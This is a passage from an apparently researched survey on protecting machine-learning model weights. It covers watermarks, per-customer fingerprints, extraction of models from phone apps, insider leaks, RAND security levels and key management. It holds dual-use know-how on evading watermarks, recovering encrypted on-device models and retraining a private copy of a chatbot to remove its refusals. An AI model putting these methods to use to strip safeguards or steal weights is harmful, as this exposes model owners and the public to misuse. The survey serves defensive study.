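More recent designs assume a more capable host. *CTCC* (2025) links its trigger to a relationship between several turns of a conversation. Its threat model includes model merging, in which the host combines the stolen model's weights with those of other models to dilute the mark. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) mixes languages in its triggers to make them close enough to natural text to pass a filter. *iSeal* (2025) assumes that the host controls both the weights and the software that produces the answers, and claims to be the first practical and reliable defence against such a host. Nine months later, *Targeted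 Counterfactual Fingerprinting* still described checking whether a deployed model comes from a protected one as "a critical unsolved challenge".

None of the ten tests by Nasery and colleagues involved distillation. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a watermark built as a separate circuit beside the network. The circuit checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and if it finds one, it changes the answer in a way the owner can recognise. The watermark survives fine-tuning, which doesn't alter the circuit, but it can be lost in distillation because a student network that learns from ordinary answers never acquires the circuit. The proofs also cover only attackers who can do nothing but send queries, whereas a host with the files could look for the circuit and disconnect it.

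### False claims of ownership

A watermark check can also help someone claim a model that isn't theirs. A fraudster can send 100 strange inputs to a public service, write down the answers, and present the list as a secret watermark, which the service will match perfectly. *iSeal* raises the same objection to identifying models by their natural behaviour, since anyone with access to the service can extract similar features and claim the model.

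The tiny probabilities calculated above therefore count as evidence only if the claimant fixed the triggers and labels before seeing the suspect's answers. Adi and colleagues ensure this with a commitment, the cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. The owner publishes the sealed triggers and labels with a date, after which nobody can read them and the owner can't change them. In a dispute, the owner opens the envelope for a judge, who checks the contents and sends the triggers to the suspect service.

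Once the triggers are public, the host can train the model to stop responding to them. The owner can therefore disclose them only to a trusted judge, or plant several sets and reveal one in each dispute. Adi and colleagues also outline a zero-knowledge proof that would convince a verifier that the triggers match without disclosing them, but they leave an efficient version as an open problem.

Requiring a sealed list also helps against a thief who plants a second watermark in a stolen copy and claims to be the owner. If the real owner published a commitment first, the dates support the owner's claim, and the owner can also produce an older copy that contains only the original mark. Ownership is harder to prove for an owner who never registered anything. For methods that plant no mark, the 2025 copyright survey describes FIT-Print, which tries to prevent false claims by making the suspect's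 answers match a signature that the owner chose in advance.

### Whether watermarks deter public hosting

The argument for deterrence is that a host will not open a public service because it expects the owner to find the service, the mark to have survived, the evidence to convince a court or platform, and the penalty to exceed what the copy earned.

A host faces a penalty only if every step succeeds. If, for illustration, each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of hosts would face a penalty, and the penalty would have to exceed four times their profit to make hosting unprofitable on average.

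The owner first has to find the service, and a watermark doesn't alert the owner to it. Lederer and colleagues call ownership verification a weak form of protection because the owner must already know or suspect that someone is misusing the model. Namba and Sakuma note that an owner may have to search a large number of services and can't send many queries to each.

The coding company Cursor is an example of discovery by other means. In March 2026 it released a model called Composer 2 under its own name. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users noticed references to Kimi and demanded an explanation, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot,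 but said that base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing work. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time.

The dispute over Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was about credit, and the model was not stolen. Moonshot's statement, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks. According to Rude Vulture's *AI Coding Agent Caught Slapping Their Name*, the model's public licence requires prominent disclosure from companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's revenue was well above that threshold, but its licence ran through Fireworks and may have had different terms.

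Whether the owner's check detects a copy depends on how hard the host tries to evade it. The check will detect a copy that the host puts online unchanged. A host who uses the attacks from Nasery and colleagues can evade most of the schemes they tested with little downside. However, the host can't confirm that it has escaped detection, because it doesn't know the triggers or how many marks the owner planted. That uncertainty may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it matters less to an anonymous operator.

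Lederer and colleagues report that the rights holder generally bears the burden of proof. The clearest court ruling so far concerns the video app Douyin, which in June 2020 launched an effect that turns users' faces into manga characters in real time. Seven weeks later, the company Yiruike launched a very similar effect in its B612 app. Douyin sued over the architecture and parameters of the model behind the effect and asked for more than 5 million yuan.

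On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the court considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to the model, compared the two models' structures and parameters, and looked for signs of independent development. The court found a high probability that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly, and counted Yiruike's failure to produce contrary evidence against the company.

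Douyin therefore won on a comparison of the models themselves, and neither of the two published summaries of the case mentions a watermark. An owner who can only query a service has less evidence. Trigger matches may still help by giving a court a reason to order the host to hand over its weights, which could then be compared directly with the owner's.

Persuading the public takes less proof. Huang reports in *Is Plagiarism a Stain on Open-Source AI?* that in 2024, three US-based developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, were accused of copying parts of a model by a Tsinghua University lab and the start-up ModelBest. Nasery and colleagues identify the developers' model as Llama3-V and write that public scrutiny using black-box tests led to its withdrawal. The original model was openly available, so outsiders could query both models and compare the answers. They couldn't have done that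 if the original had been a proprietary model that its owner had never made public.

The owner's last step is to seek a legal remedy. The Beijing court protected Douyin's model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law and rejected copyright as a basis, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). China's Supreme People's Court later listed the ruling among the typical cases it publishes to help lower courts decide consistently. But the Beijing court relied on the fact that the two companies competed, with similar products and overlapping users, and the appeal ended more than four and a half years after the copied effect appeared. An owner may have no one to sue if the copy turns up on an anonymous site abroad.

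If the host has distilled the model, the owner's legal position is even weaker. In 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect tens of millions of exchanges with Claude as training data. Anthropic complained that Alibaba had broken Anthropic's terms, but Gizmodo notes that it did not accuse the company of anything definitively illegal.

Even a successful remedy may affect only the public service. A platform can take down a listing, and a court can order a company to stop selling access and pay damages. Either action can end the host's income from the service, but a host that still has a copy can put it back online under a new name or use it privately.

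## The attacker who uses a copy in private

A private-use attacker runs an unauthorised copy of a model where the owner cannot see its inputs or outputs. The copy has no public endpoint where outsiders can send queries, and often the machine has no network connection. The attacker holds any logs the software keeps. The owner therefore has nowhere to send the test queries that Namba and Sakuma and others rely on, and the attacker has no reason to remove a watermark.

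### Who uses a copy in private

A company may want the model without paying for it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of models inside Android apps, reports that Face++, a Chinese seller of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline on any number of devices. It conservatively estimates that developing a comparable model would cost about $772,000, including $725,000 to pay five engineers for a year. Those figures are for small image models; developing a language model may cost millions, according to *TZ-LLM* (2025), which describes a system for protecting language models on phones.

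A competitor may study the copy without putting it into a product, and use what it learns about the architecture and the model's failures to improve its own model. Fraudsters can also study a copy in private to learn how to fool the model. Sun and colleagues found the same liveness-detection model, which checks that the camera is filming a living person, in 81 apps, so a method that fools it could help an attacker against all of them.

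The owner of a phone or laptop can extract a model from an app. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) assumes that this person controls the operating system, memory and storage, and will succeed in copying anything that is ever unencrypted there. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a 2026 survey of AI on phones, rates such attacks as more practical than many others because attackers can work on their own installation. They don't break into anyone else's phone, so there is no victim to notice the attack.

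Finally, a user may want a chatbot that answers requests its developer trained it to refuse. If this person downloaded the weights lawfully, only their use of the model breaks the licence.

### The same stolen model in two firms

Suppose two manufacturers obtain copies of a stolen network that sorts photographs of metal parts into ten classes, one for sound parts and nine for different defects. Before the theft, the owner watermarked the network with 100 trigger pictures. Firm A puts its copy on a website and charges customers for each photograph it sorts. Firm B installs its copy on a computer beside its conveyor belt, where a camera photographs each part and a mechanical arm removes the defective ones.

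Once the owner finds Firm A's website, it can send the 100 pictures, and even 60 matches would rule out coincidence. The owner can't send Firm B a single picture. In general,

P(detection) = P(the owner can query the copy) × P(the answers prove a match)

For Firm B the first factor is zero, and a better watermark improves only the second. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) points out that a thief can use a watermarked model "without arousing suspicion".

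The owner could buy Firm B's products and notice that few of them have cracks, but any good inspection system would have that effect.

Now suppose Firm B also inspects parts from outside suppliers and tells each supplier which defect it found. The owner could pose as a supplier, stick a trigger picture on a part, and read the rejection slip. This would be slow but would work in principle. Some real uses offer a similar opportunity. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps with models on the device. Some of these apps compare a video of the applicant with the photo on an identity card, so an outsider can supply the video and learn the decision.

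A yes-or-no decision gives the owner less evidence than a choice among ten classes. If an unrelated model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each trigger, six matches in a row have a probability of one in a million. If it has a one-in-two chance, the owner needs 20 in a row for about the same probability. For the purpose of detection, a copy is private only if outsiders cannot choose an input and see the result. A firm that never advertises its model may still let outsiders do both.

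### How a private copy can still come to light

Some firms publish the output of a model they run in private. A retailer might use a stolen language model to write its product descriptions, and the owner could check them for a statistical habit trained into the weights, such as a preference for a secret list of words. Suppose an ordinary model picks listed words half the time and the marked model picks them 60% of the time. In 1,000 words, the owner would expect 600 listed words instead of 500. If each word were an independent choice, fewer than one in a billion unrelated texts would reach 600. In 100 words, the owner would expect 60 instead of 50, and about 3% of unrelated texts would also reach 60. An owner who scanned a million unrelated texts of that length would get almost 30,000 false alarms.

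The behavior that identifies a copy has to be in the weights, because a mark that the owner's servers add to each answer disappears when someone runs the copy on other software. Rewriting the text also weakens the evidence that it came from the copy, and a copy that controls a factory's sorting arm produces no published text to check.

A thief may also publish the model itself inside another app. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that app stores watermark the models in apps before releasing them and keep a database of triggers and expected answers. The store could then test suspect apps automatically, without help from the developer. In tests with image classifiers, the watermarked models gave the expected answers to the triggers more than 80% of the time. But the store can only test apps that it can run, and a company that installs the model only on its staff's phones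 can bypass the store. The 2026 *SoK* adds that a thief can disrupt the check by converting the model to another format or by putting code between the app's inputs and the model.

An audit would let the owner send triggers to a copy that is used in private. A licence can give the owner the right to an audit, but someone who stole the model won't have signed a licence. The audited firm may also show the auditor a different machine. Comparing files is less reliable than sending triggers, because the firm may have re-encrypted the model. Huang and colleagues consider marks that require access to the weights impractical for this reason.

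Whistleblowers are a bigger risk for a company than for an individual who runs a copied model alone at home. In a factory, the engineers who installed the network, the manager who approved it or an accountant who noticed the missing invoice might report it.

Police or a court can seize a machine, and if investigators can decrypt its disk, they can compare the weights with the model owner's. But they need a reason to seize it. In the Douyin case, the reason was a video effect that anyone with the rival's app could see. In the case of Firm B's conveyor belt, they would have no reason unless someone told them about the copy.

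All of these routes could expose a large company, but they are much less likely to expose a careful individual. Nobody can calculate how often they fail, because undiscovered copies aren't counted.

### How often apps ship unprotected models

Researchers can measure how easy it is to get a private copy by installing apps on their own phones and acting as the attacker. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on models that run on devices: 17 papers on attacks, 44 on defences and 10 earlier surveys. Only four of the attack papers are mainly about stealing the model, compared with about half of the defence papers.

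In the best-known count, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 popular apps from one American and two Chinese stores and found models in 1,468 of them. In their survey *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same detection tool on about 210,000 Android app files from 2020 onward. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), the newest count, covers the models that Apple builds into its operating systems to filter text messages, rank suggestions and analyse photos.

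| Study | What the researchers examined | Share with readable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 Android apps with models | 41% of apps |
| Nayan and colleagues | About 16,500 models from Android apps | 49% of models, or 34% if identical models count once |
| Agyemang and colleagues | 1,137 model files from Apple systems | 32% of files |

The percentages don't form a trend, because each study counted something different. In Nayan and colleagues' Android data, though, the unprotected share rose between 2020 and 2023. That study collected 16,500 models, about half of them unprotected, though Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that it "successfully extracted" all 16,500.

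The averages also hide large differences between app stores. In the sample by Sun and colleagues, 66% of apps with models on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant encrypted them, compared with 26% on Google Play. The Apple count includes copies of the same model for different devices, and some of the files were identified with a loose test. Of the 281 files classed as raw weights, 43 showed no variation in the sampled values, so they may contain something else.

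Many developers skip encryption at rest even though decryption is fast. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte model on a Pixel 6 phone in 0.02 seconds. They suspect that tools limited to one vendor's products or one machine-learning framework put developers off. Huang and colleagues blame a lack of awareness and expertise. When Sun and colleagues warned 12 major vendors, five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could do.

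Some developers may not care that their weights are readable. A small text-message filter is worth little to a thief, and the researchers could get many of the files from Apple's publicly distributed system software without opening a phone. They reported three findings to Apple, not including the readable weights, and Apple replied that none of the three crossed a security boundary.

### How often researchers recovered encrypted models

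Sun and colleagues also ran apps on their own phones and searched the memory for decrypted models. They tried 82 apps, got the model to run in 29, and recovered it from 18. That is 62% of the apps in which the model ran (the paper's abstract gives 66%) and 22% of all 82. Because developers buy models from the same suppliers, the 18 models also appeared in other apps, 347 in total.

Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them together and encrypted the package, yet the team still recovered them. A malware detector left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features the model takes as input, and the team recovered that list too.

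When Nayan and colleagues tried the same tool on ten encrypted models, they got nothing usable. Some apps blocked the tool, and others never ran the model. Several required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account, which the researchers didn't have. A local customer of the bank would have both, so the result is partly due to who the attackers were.

Huang and colleagues also found that the 2020 method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a pilot study. They improved it, then watermarked the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps (81%), which required a working copy of each model. Some of the 403 apps had unencrypted models, so the 81% does not measure success against encryption.

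An attacker who only wants the model's answers for private use may not need the weights. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a tool that finds the parts of an app needed to run its model and calls them directly, bypassing licence checks. It reused the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. A competitor who wants to fine-tune the model would still need the weights.

The 2026 *SoK* concludes that stealing models from phones remains "far from trivial", because developers use their own encryption methods and unusual file formats. This fits the results for a thief who wants thousands of models at once, since encryption at rest makes bulk copying much harder, as Nayan and colleagues also note. But a patient attacker who wants one model and has a legitimate account has a good chance of stealing it.

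Most of the evidence comes from small models. The models that Sun and colleagues list as recovered ranged from 160 kilobytes to 20 megabytes. Language models are far larger, but *TZ-LLM* assumes that they have the same basic weakness, since the owner of a phone can remove the manufacturer's restrictions and read the phone's memory.

### Running a model without its safeguards

Someone with a private copy of a chatbot can retrain it to remove its refusals and use the result without anyone watching. An ownership watermark does not help here, because it identifies who made the model, which nobody disputes, and does not limit what the model will do.

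Researchers on tamper resistance try to make safeguards harder to train away. They test a safeguard by acting as an attacker with a private copy of the model. Starting with the finished weights, they apply several kinds of further training within a set budget of data and computing power, then measure how well the altered model performs on harmful tasks, often with a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. They also check the model's ordinary abilities, since neither a safeguard nor an attack is useful if it ruins the model.

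With invented numbers, suppose a model without the safeguard scores 65% on the dangerous-knowledge test and the protected model scores 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the protected model scores 60% after retraining, the attack has recovered

(60 − 27) / (65 − 27) = 87%

of the ability that the safeguard suppressed. If it scores 30%, the attack has recovered only 8%, at least with that budget.

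A safeguard's worst test result matters more than its average, because an attacker with a private copy can make as many attempts as their budget allows and keep the best model. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. A test also covers only the kinds of training that the researchers thought of. Passing it shows that the attacks they tried would take more resources than they used, but doesn't prove that the safeguard is permanent.

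A device may run an altered model without detecting the change. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in the weight file of a small Apple model that predicts a user's interactions, which flipped seven of eight test predictions. They saw no check that the weights were intact. They ran the test on a virtual iPhone with Apple's restrictions removed, and the model had no refusals to remove. But a safeguard that relies on the phone to reject altered weights would have failed in this setup.

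### Protection before or during use

If the owner can't detect private use, protection has to work before or while the copy runs. *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) makes this argument against watermarks and recipient fingerprints, which help after a dispute has begun but are "helpless against illegal usage and model theft". MaungMaung and Kiya require a stolen model to be unusable without the secret key, even if the thief retrains it with a forged key.

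Before releasing a model, the owner can choose who receives the weights or keep the most dangerous abilities out of it. During use, the model can depend on a key or on protected hardware that the host cannot read.

A licence server is a simpler option. Face++ sold a cheaper licence, at $10,000 for up to 10,000 authorisations, that required each device to contact the company before using the software, so the company could count devices. Sun and colleagues note that with the offline licence, a supplier can hardly tell whether anyone has stolen its model. But a model that needs an online check can't be used in places without a connection, where on-device models are most useful. And if the check is ordinary software on the attacker's phone, a tool like DeMistify may bypass it.

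These defences are arguably unnecessary against large firms. A big manufacturer has a reputation and assets to lose, and too many employees to keep a secret reliably. If its licence allows audits, it will probably pay for the model instead of risking a lawsuit over a fee it would barely notice.

For large firms that have signed a licence, this is a good argument, and it covers much of the commercial risk. It gets weaker as the chance of an audit falls. If cheating saves $200,000 a year and the owner has a 5% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies, and considered illegal use likely. The supplier could have looked for those apps in public stores, but software inside a factory would be harder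 to find.

Contracts don't bind people who never signed them, and paying damages can't undo the harm if someone removes a model's safeguards and misuses it. An owner can audit all ten hospitals that license its radiology network, but it can't audit all ten million users of an app that contains the same network.

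## Insiders and authorised recipients who leak

The easiest way to get an unauthorised copy of a model may be through a person with legitimate access. That person may have no interest in running the model, but an engineer who posts the weights on a forum makes them available to everyone who wants to run it.

The American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), its study of how to protect the most capable models from theft. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A spy can bribe an employee, threaten the employee's family, or train someone to apply for a sensitive job. Spies can also lie about who they are and what they want. For example, an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help with a scheme that supposedly slows it down.

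Outsiders can also take over an insider's access. Attackers broke into the password manager LastPass by installing a password-recording program on an employee's home computer. Protections against dishonest staff therefore also help against thieves who use an honest employee's account.

### What each insider holds

The owner's engineers may be able to read the plain weights. Locking the customers' copies, or sealing them in a TEE on the customers' machines, doesn't stop these engineers from copying the model before it ships. The owner has to restrict them directly, with permissions, logs, a second person's approval and limits on how much data can leave the building. These limits are hard to enforce on a laptop, and researchers sometimes still keep weights on theirs, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

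The host's administrators control the machine. Encryption at rest stops an administrator who handles only disks and backups, but not one who can read the memory while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) with remote attestation is meant to keep out both. Software obfuscation offers weaker protection. *CloakLM* shuffles the weights in GPU memory so that a raw memory dump is hard to reassemble. This can hinder someone with a hardware probe, but it is not designed to stop anyone who controls the serving machine's operating system or can read the map of where each piece went.

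A licensed customer has a working copy of the model and whatever is needed to run it. Any employee who can read the weights file can forward it, along with the software key if one is needed to unlock the weights. The contract still binds the customer, and a fingerprint unique to each customer's copy may show where a leaked copy came from. Keeping the key inside a chip makes the forwarded file much less useful.

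A key is useless without the locked weights file, so the owner can reduce the risk by giving keys and files to different staff. This separation doesn't help in the 2020 locking scheme by Chakraborty and colleagues, because that file is public.

### Leaks from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access. According to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan on March 3, a week after Meta started taking applications. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta could reject further applicants and ask websites to remove copies, but it could not recall the weights. If all approved researchers received identical files, no one could tell from the leaked file whose copy it was.

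The French company Mistral had a model leaked through a customer. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users soon noticed its high test scores and suspected that Mistral had made it. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers".

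Mensch described the leaked file as a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. He did not explain how Mistral had traced the leak. The watermark may have identified the customer, but Mistral could also have recognised the version or asked around. Mensch commented that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file. By then, other users had already made an unquantised version.

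RAND cites reports on both incidents as evidence that leading models have already leaked and cannot be retrieved, though it treats only one as a clear case.

In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reported that they had guessed its location. One member was an Anthropic contractor, according to an AllSides article with the same title (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had used Mythos continuously since the model's release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report.

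The reports describe people using the running model, not copying its weights, although the headlines call this a leak. Anthropic could therefore still close the accounts, move the model and check the logs, which Meta could not do once LLaMA was on 4chan.

### Attacker grades and security levels

RAND sorts attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the attackers' money, skills, staff and existing access. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and, using expert estimates, scores the feasibility of each from 1 to 5 for every grade. It then defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection needed to stop attacks of the same-numbered grade, and includes everything from the levels below.

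| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of limits on access |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of staff have access, and a log records it |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights through interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits how much data can leave |
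| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nobody works with the system alone |

Insiders belong to OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, though some of the measures differ. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 covers only some of them, since an employee recruited by an intelligence service may be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation.

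At SL3, no more than 20 people can make copies of the weights, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Up to 50 people can work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Another 100 can run their own code on them if the system limits its output. Some of the experts thought weights could be secure only if no more than a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

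Limiting output works because weight files are large. RAND gives the example of a connection that lets out 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. A one-terabyte model would take almost three centuries to steal at that rate. But RAND also suggests giving up to 50 researchers one gigabyte a month each, and together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year.

Leakers might not need the whole file, because models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits. Rounding a one-terabyte file from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks it to 250 gigabytes. One researcher would need 21 years to remove the smaller file, but 50 working together would need only five months. RAND advises owners to set limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

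The higher levels also conflict with the usual way of licensing a model. SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars all third parties. An owner who gives a hospital a plain copy of the weights meets neither standard, however carefully the owner watches its own staff. For models that run on a customer's premises, SL5 requires sealed hardware modules that never output the weights, and in 2024 RAND knew of no such device.

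SL3's personnel measures are more conventional and include background checks, repeat screening every six months for staff with access, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. The study cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. It also suggests placing fake weights on a server that no employee should open, so that any access triggers an alarm, but many experts doubted that such traps work.

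Later work has extended the framework. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the framework's top level into a standard for AI data centres. *AI Security Priorities* calls for staff vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the know-how behind models and lists 44 ways to steal it. An insider can pass on some of this know-how in a short conversation, so limits on data leaving the building do little to protect that part.

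### Marking each customer's copy

An ownership watermark shows who made a model, but to trace a leak, the owner needs a different mark in each copy. Lederer and colleagues describe this recipient fingerprinting as an extension of watermarking and note that owners of images, films and databases already use it widely.

Suppose the firm with the radiology network licenses it to four hospitals, North, East, South and West. Two bits are enough to tell them apart, so the firm uses the two weights of the neuron from the earlier examples, 0.8 and −0.6. It raises a weight by 0.001 to store a 1 or lowers it by 0.001 to store a 0.

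| Hospital | Pattern | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| North | 00 | 0.799, −0.601 |
| East | 01 | 0.799, −0.599 |
| South | 10 | 0.801, −0.601 |
| West | 11 | 0.801, −0.599 |

For the inputs 2.0 and 0.5, East's copy of the neuron outputs 1.3985 instead of 1.4, a difference that will rarely affect a diagnosis. If a file with the weights 0.799 and −0.599 appears online, the firm knows it came from East's copy.

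Quantisation would erase a mark this small, since rounding to one decimal place turns all four copies back into 0.8 and −0.6. Practical schemes therefore spread each bit over many weights. Lederer and colleagues warn that most attacks on watermarks also work on fingerprints. However, if a leaked copy is posted online, the owner can check it more easily by downloading the file and examining the weights directly instead of sending queries to a service.

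A match also doesn't show who leaked the file. East's administrator may have posted it, or a hacker may have stolen it from East. The firm has all four marked copies, so one of its employees could leak East's version and let the hospital take the blame.

### When customers compare copies

East and South can remove the two-bit mark by averaging their copies. The average of 0.799 and 0.801 is 0.800, and the average of −0.599 and −0.601 is −0.600, so they get the unmarked original.

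East and South can also frame a hospital that took no part. They compare their files and see that both weights differ, so they know both are marked. If they choose the lower value for each weight, they get 0.799 and −0.601, which is North's pattern. Choosing the higher values gives them West's pattern.

A collusion-resistant code prevents this by using many more marks and hiding what each one means. Suppose the firm picks 1,200 secret places in the weights and divides them into three groups of 400, X, Y and Z. Any one hospital's copy has the same bit at all 400 places in a group.

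| Hospital | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| East | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The places are scattered through the file in random order. East and South can find the 400 places in Y, because their copies differ there. But they cannot find the places in X, where both have 0, or in Z, where both have 1.

After a leak, the firm counts the 1s in each group and calls the totals x, y and z. It then calculates one number for each hospital:

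- North: x
- East: y − x
- South: z − y
- West: 400 − z

The firm accuses every hospital whose number is at least 100. The four numbers always add up to 400, so at least one must reach 100.

If East and South set half of the Y places to 1, the totals are 0, 200 and 400. East and South both get 200, and the firm accuses both. If they set all of Y to 0, they reproduce South's pattern and the firm catches only South. Averaging the copies leaves blanks in Y, and if the firm counts a blank as half a 1, it again catches both. They cannot frame North or West, because they cannot find the marks in X and Z.

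Suppose North and West collude to try to frame East. Their copies differ in all 1,200 places, but they cannot tell which places belong to X and which to Y. If they pick bits at random, X and Y each end up with about 200 ones. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 14, so East's score would reach 100 by chance only about once in a trillion attempts.

This follows an approach that Dan Boneh and James Shaw developed in the 1990s. The number of groups grows with the number of customers, so a code for thousands of customers needs a different design. In 2003, Gábor Tardos introduced randomly drawn codes whose length grows with the square of the number of colluders but only slowly with the number of customers. All these codes assume that colluders do not alter marks they have not detected. But fine-tuning or pruning can damage these marks, so the owner also has to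 embed them robustly.

In 2018, Chen, Rouhani and colleagues introduced DeepMarks, an early system for putting collusion-resistant fingerprints into a neural network's weights. They tested it on image classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, where the fingerprints survived fine-tuning, compression and collusion. Those networks are far smaller than today's language models.

The owner of a language model can mark each customer's copy by training it on a different set of secret prompts and replies. Perinucleus was designed to make this possible on a large scale. It was used to train 24,576 such pairs into a Llama model with about eight billion weights, partly to resist groups of colluding customers.

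Nasery and colleagues later defeated Perinucleus without any collusion by suppressing a model's most likely words. But the host carries out that attack in the software that produces the answers. If someone posts the weights online, the owner can run them without this software, and the model may still give the replies that identify it. A mark that fails against a public service can therefore still trace a leaked file.

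Giving customers different copies can also protect them from one another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, consider a buyer who uses their own car to find a change to a road sign that fools the car's vision model, then uses the altered sign against another buyer's car. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues rewrite each copy's parameters, without retraining, so that the copies make different mistakes.

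In tests on traffic-sign photographs, one type of attack found on one copy worked on another 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% for networks trained separately. The protection weakened gradually as more buyers pooled their copies. The tests covered only buyers who could query their copy but not read its weights, so the results do not apply to a hospital administrator who has the weights in a plain file. The method is also not designed to trace leaks.

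### Separate keys, revocation and shared control

An owner can encrypt one large model file with a single key and send that key to each of four hospitals in a small packet that only that hospital can open, so the owner doesn't have to encrypt and store the file four times. But once any hospital's software opens its packet, anyone who extracts the shared key can use it to decrypt every hospital's copy of the file.

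Encrypting a separate file for each hospital avoids the shared key, so a key found online points to the hospital that lost it. The owner can then leave that hospital out of the next update without disrupting the others. However, all four files decrypt to essentially the same model, so a thief needs to decrypt only one of them to get the weights.

An owner can revoke a key by refusing to accept it or, if it expires, by refusing to renew it. If a key lasts 30 days and the owner discovers a theft on day three, the thief can use it for another 27 days. Daily keys shorten this period but stop an honest customer's model after a day without a connection, which is a serious drawback in a car or a remote clinic. Expiry works only if the hardware or software enforces it, and a host that has copied the decrypted weights no longer needs a key.

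The owner can also guard against its own key managers by splitting a key so that no single person has it. In Shamir's secret sharing, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, any two of three people can rebuild the key, while one alone learns nothing. As a toy example, let the key be 7 and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The owner picks a random number, here 4, and computes

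f(x) = 7 + 4x

The three people receive f(1) = 0, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 8. The people with f(1) and f(2) can combine their values to see that the line rises by 4 at each step, so the key is f(0) = 0 − 4, which is 7 modulo 11. Someone who knows only that f(1) = 0 cannot rule out any of the 11 possible keys, because the slope could be anything. Real systems replace 11 with an enormous number.

If each person had an independent 1% chance of accepting a bribe, a key held by one person would have a 1% chance of leaking through bribery. If the key were split among three people so that any two could reconstruct it, the chance that at least two would accept would be about 0.03%. In practice the chances are not independent, since one recruiter may approach all three. When two people combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can also copy the key.

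RAND is particularly worried about "break glass" accounts, which give selected staff, for example in a legal or operations department, access to all relevant keys in an emergency. These accounts bypass many other defences, and some of the people who have them know little about technology. At SL5, the study rules out any way to recover a lost key. This removes these accounts as a target, but losing a key can then make the data permanently unreadable.

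### The assumption that the key never leaks

Many papers on locked models test what an attacker can do without the key. This is a reasonable way to study the lock, since a lock that can be broken without the key is useless. But such tests are a weaker basis for deciding whether to release a model, because a key is much easier to leak than the weights.

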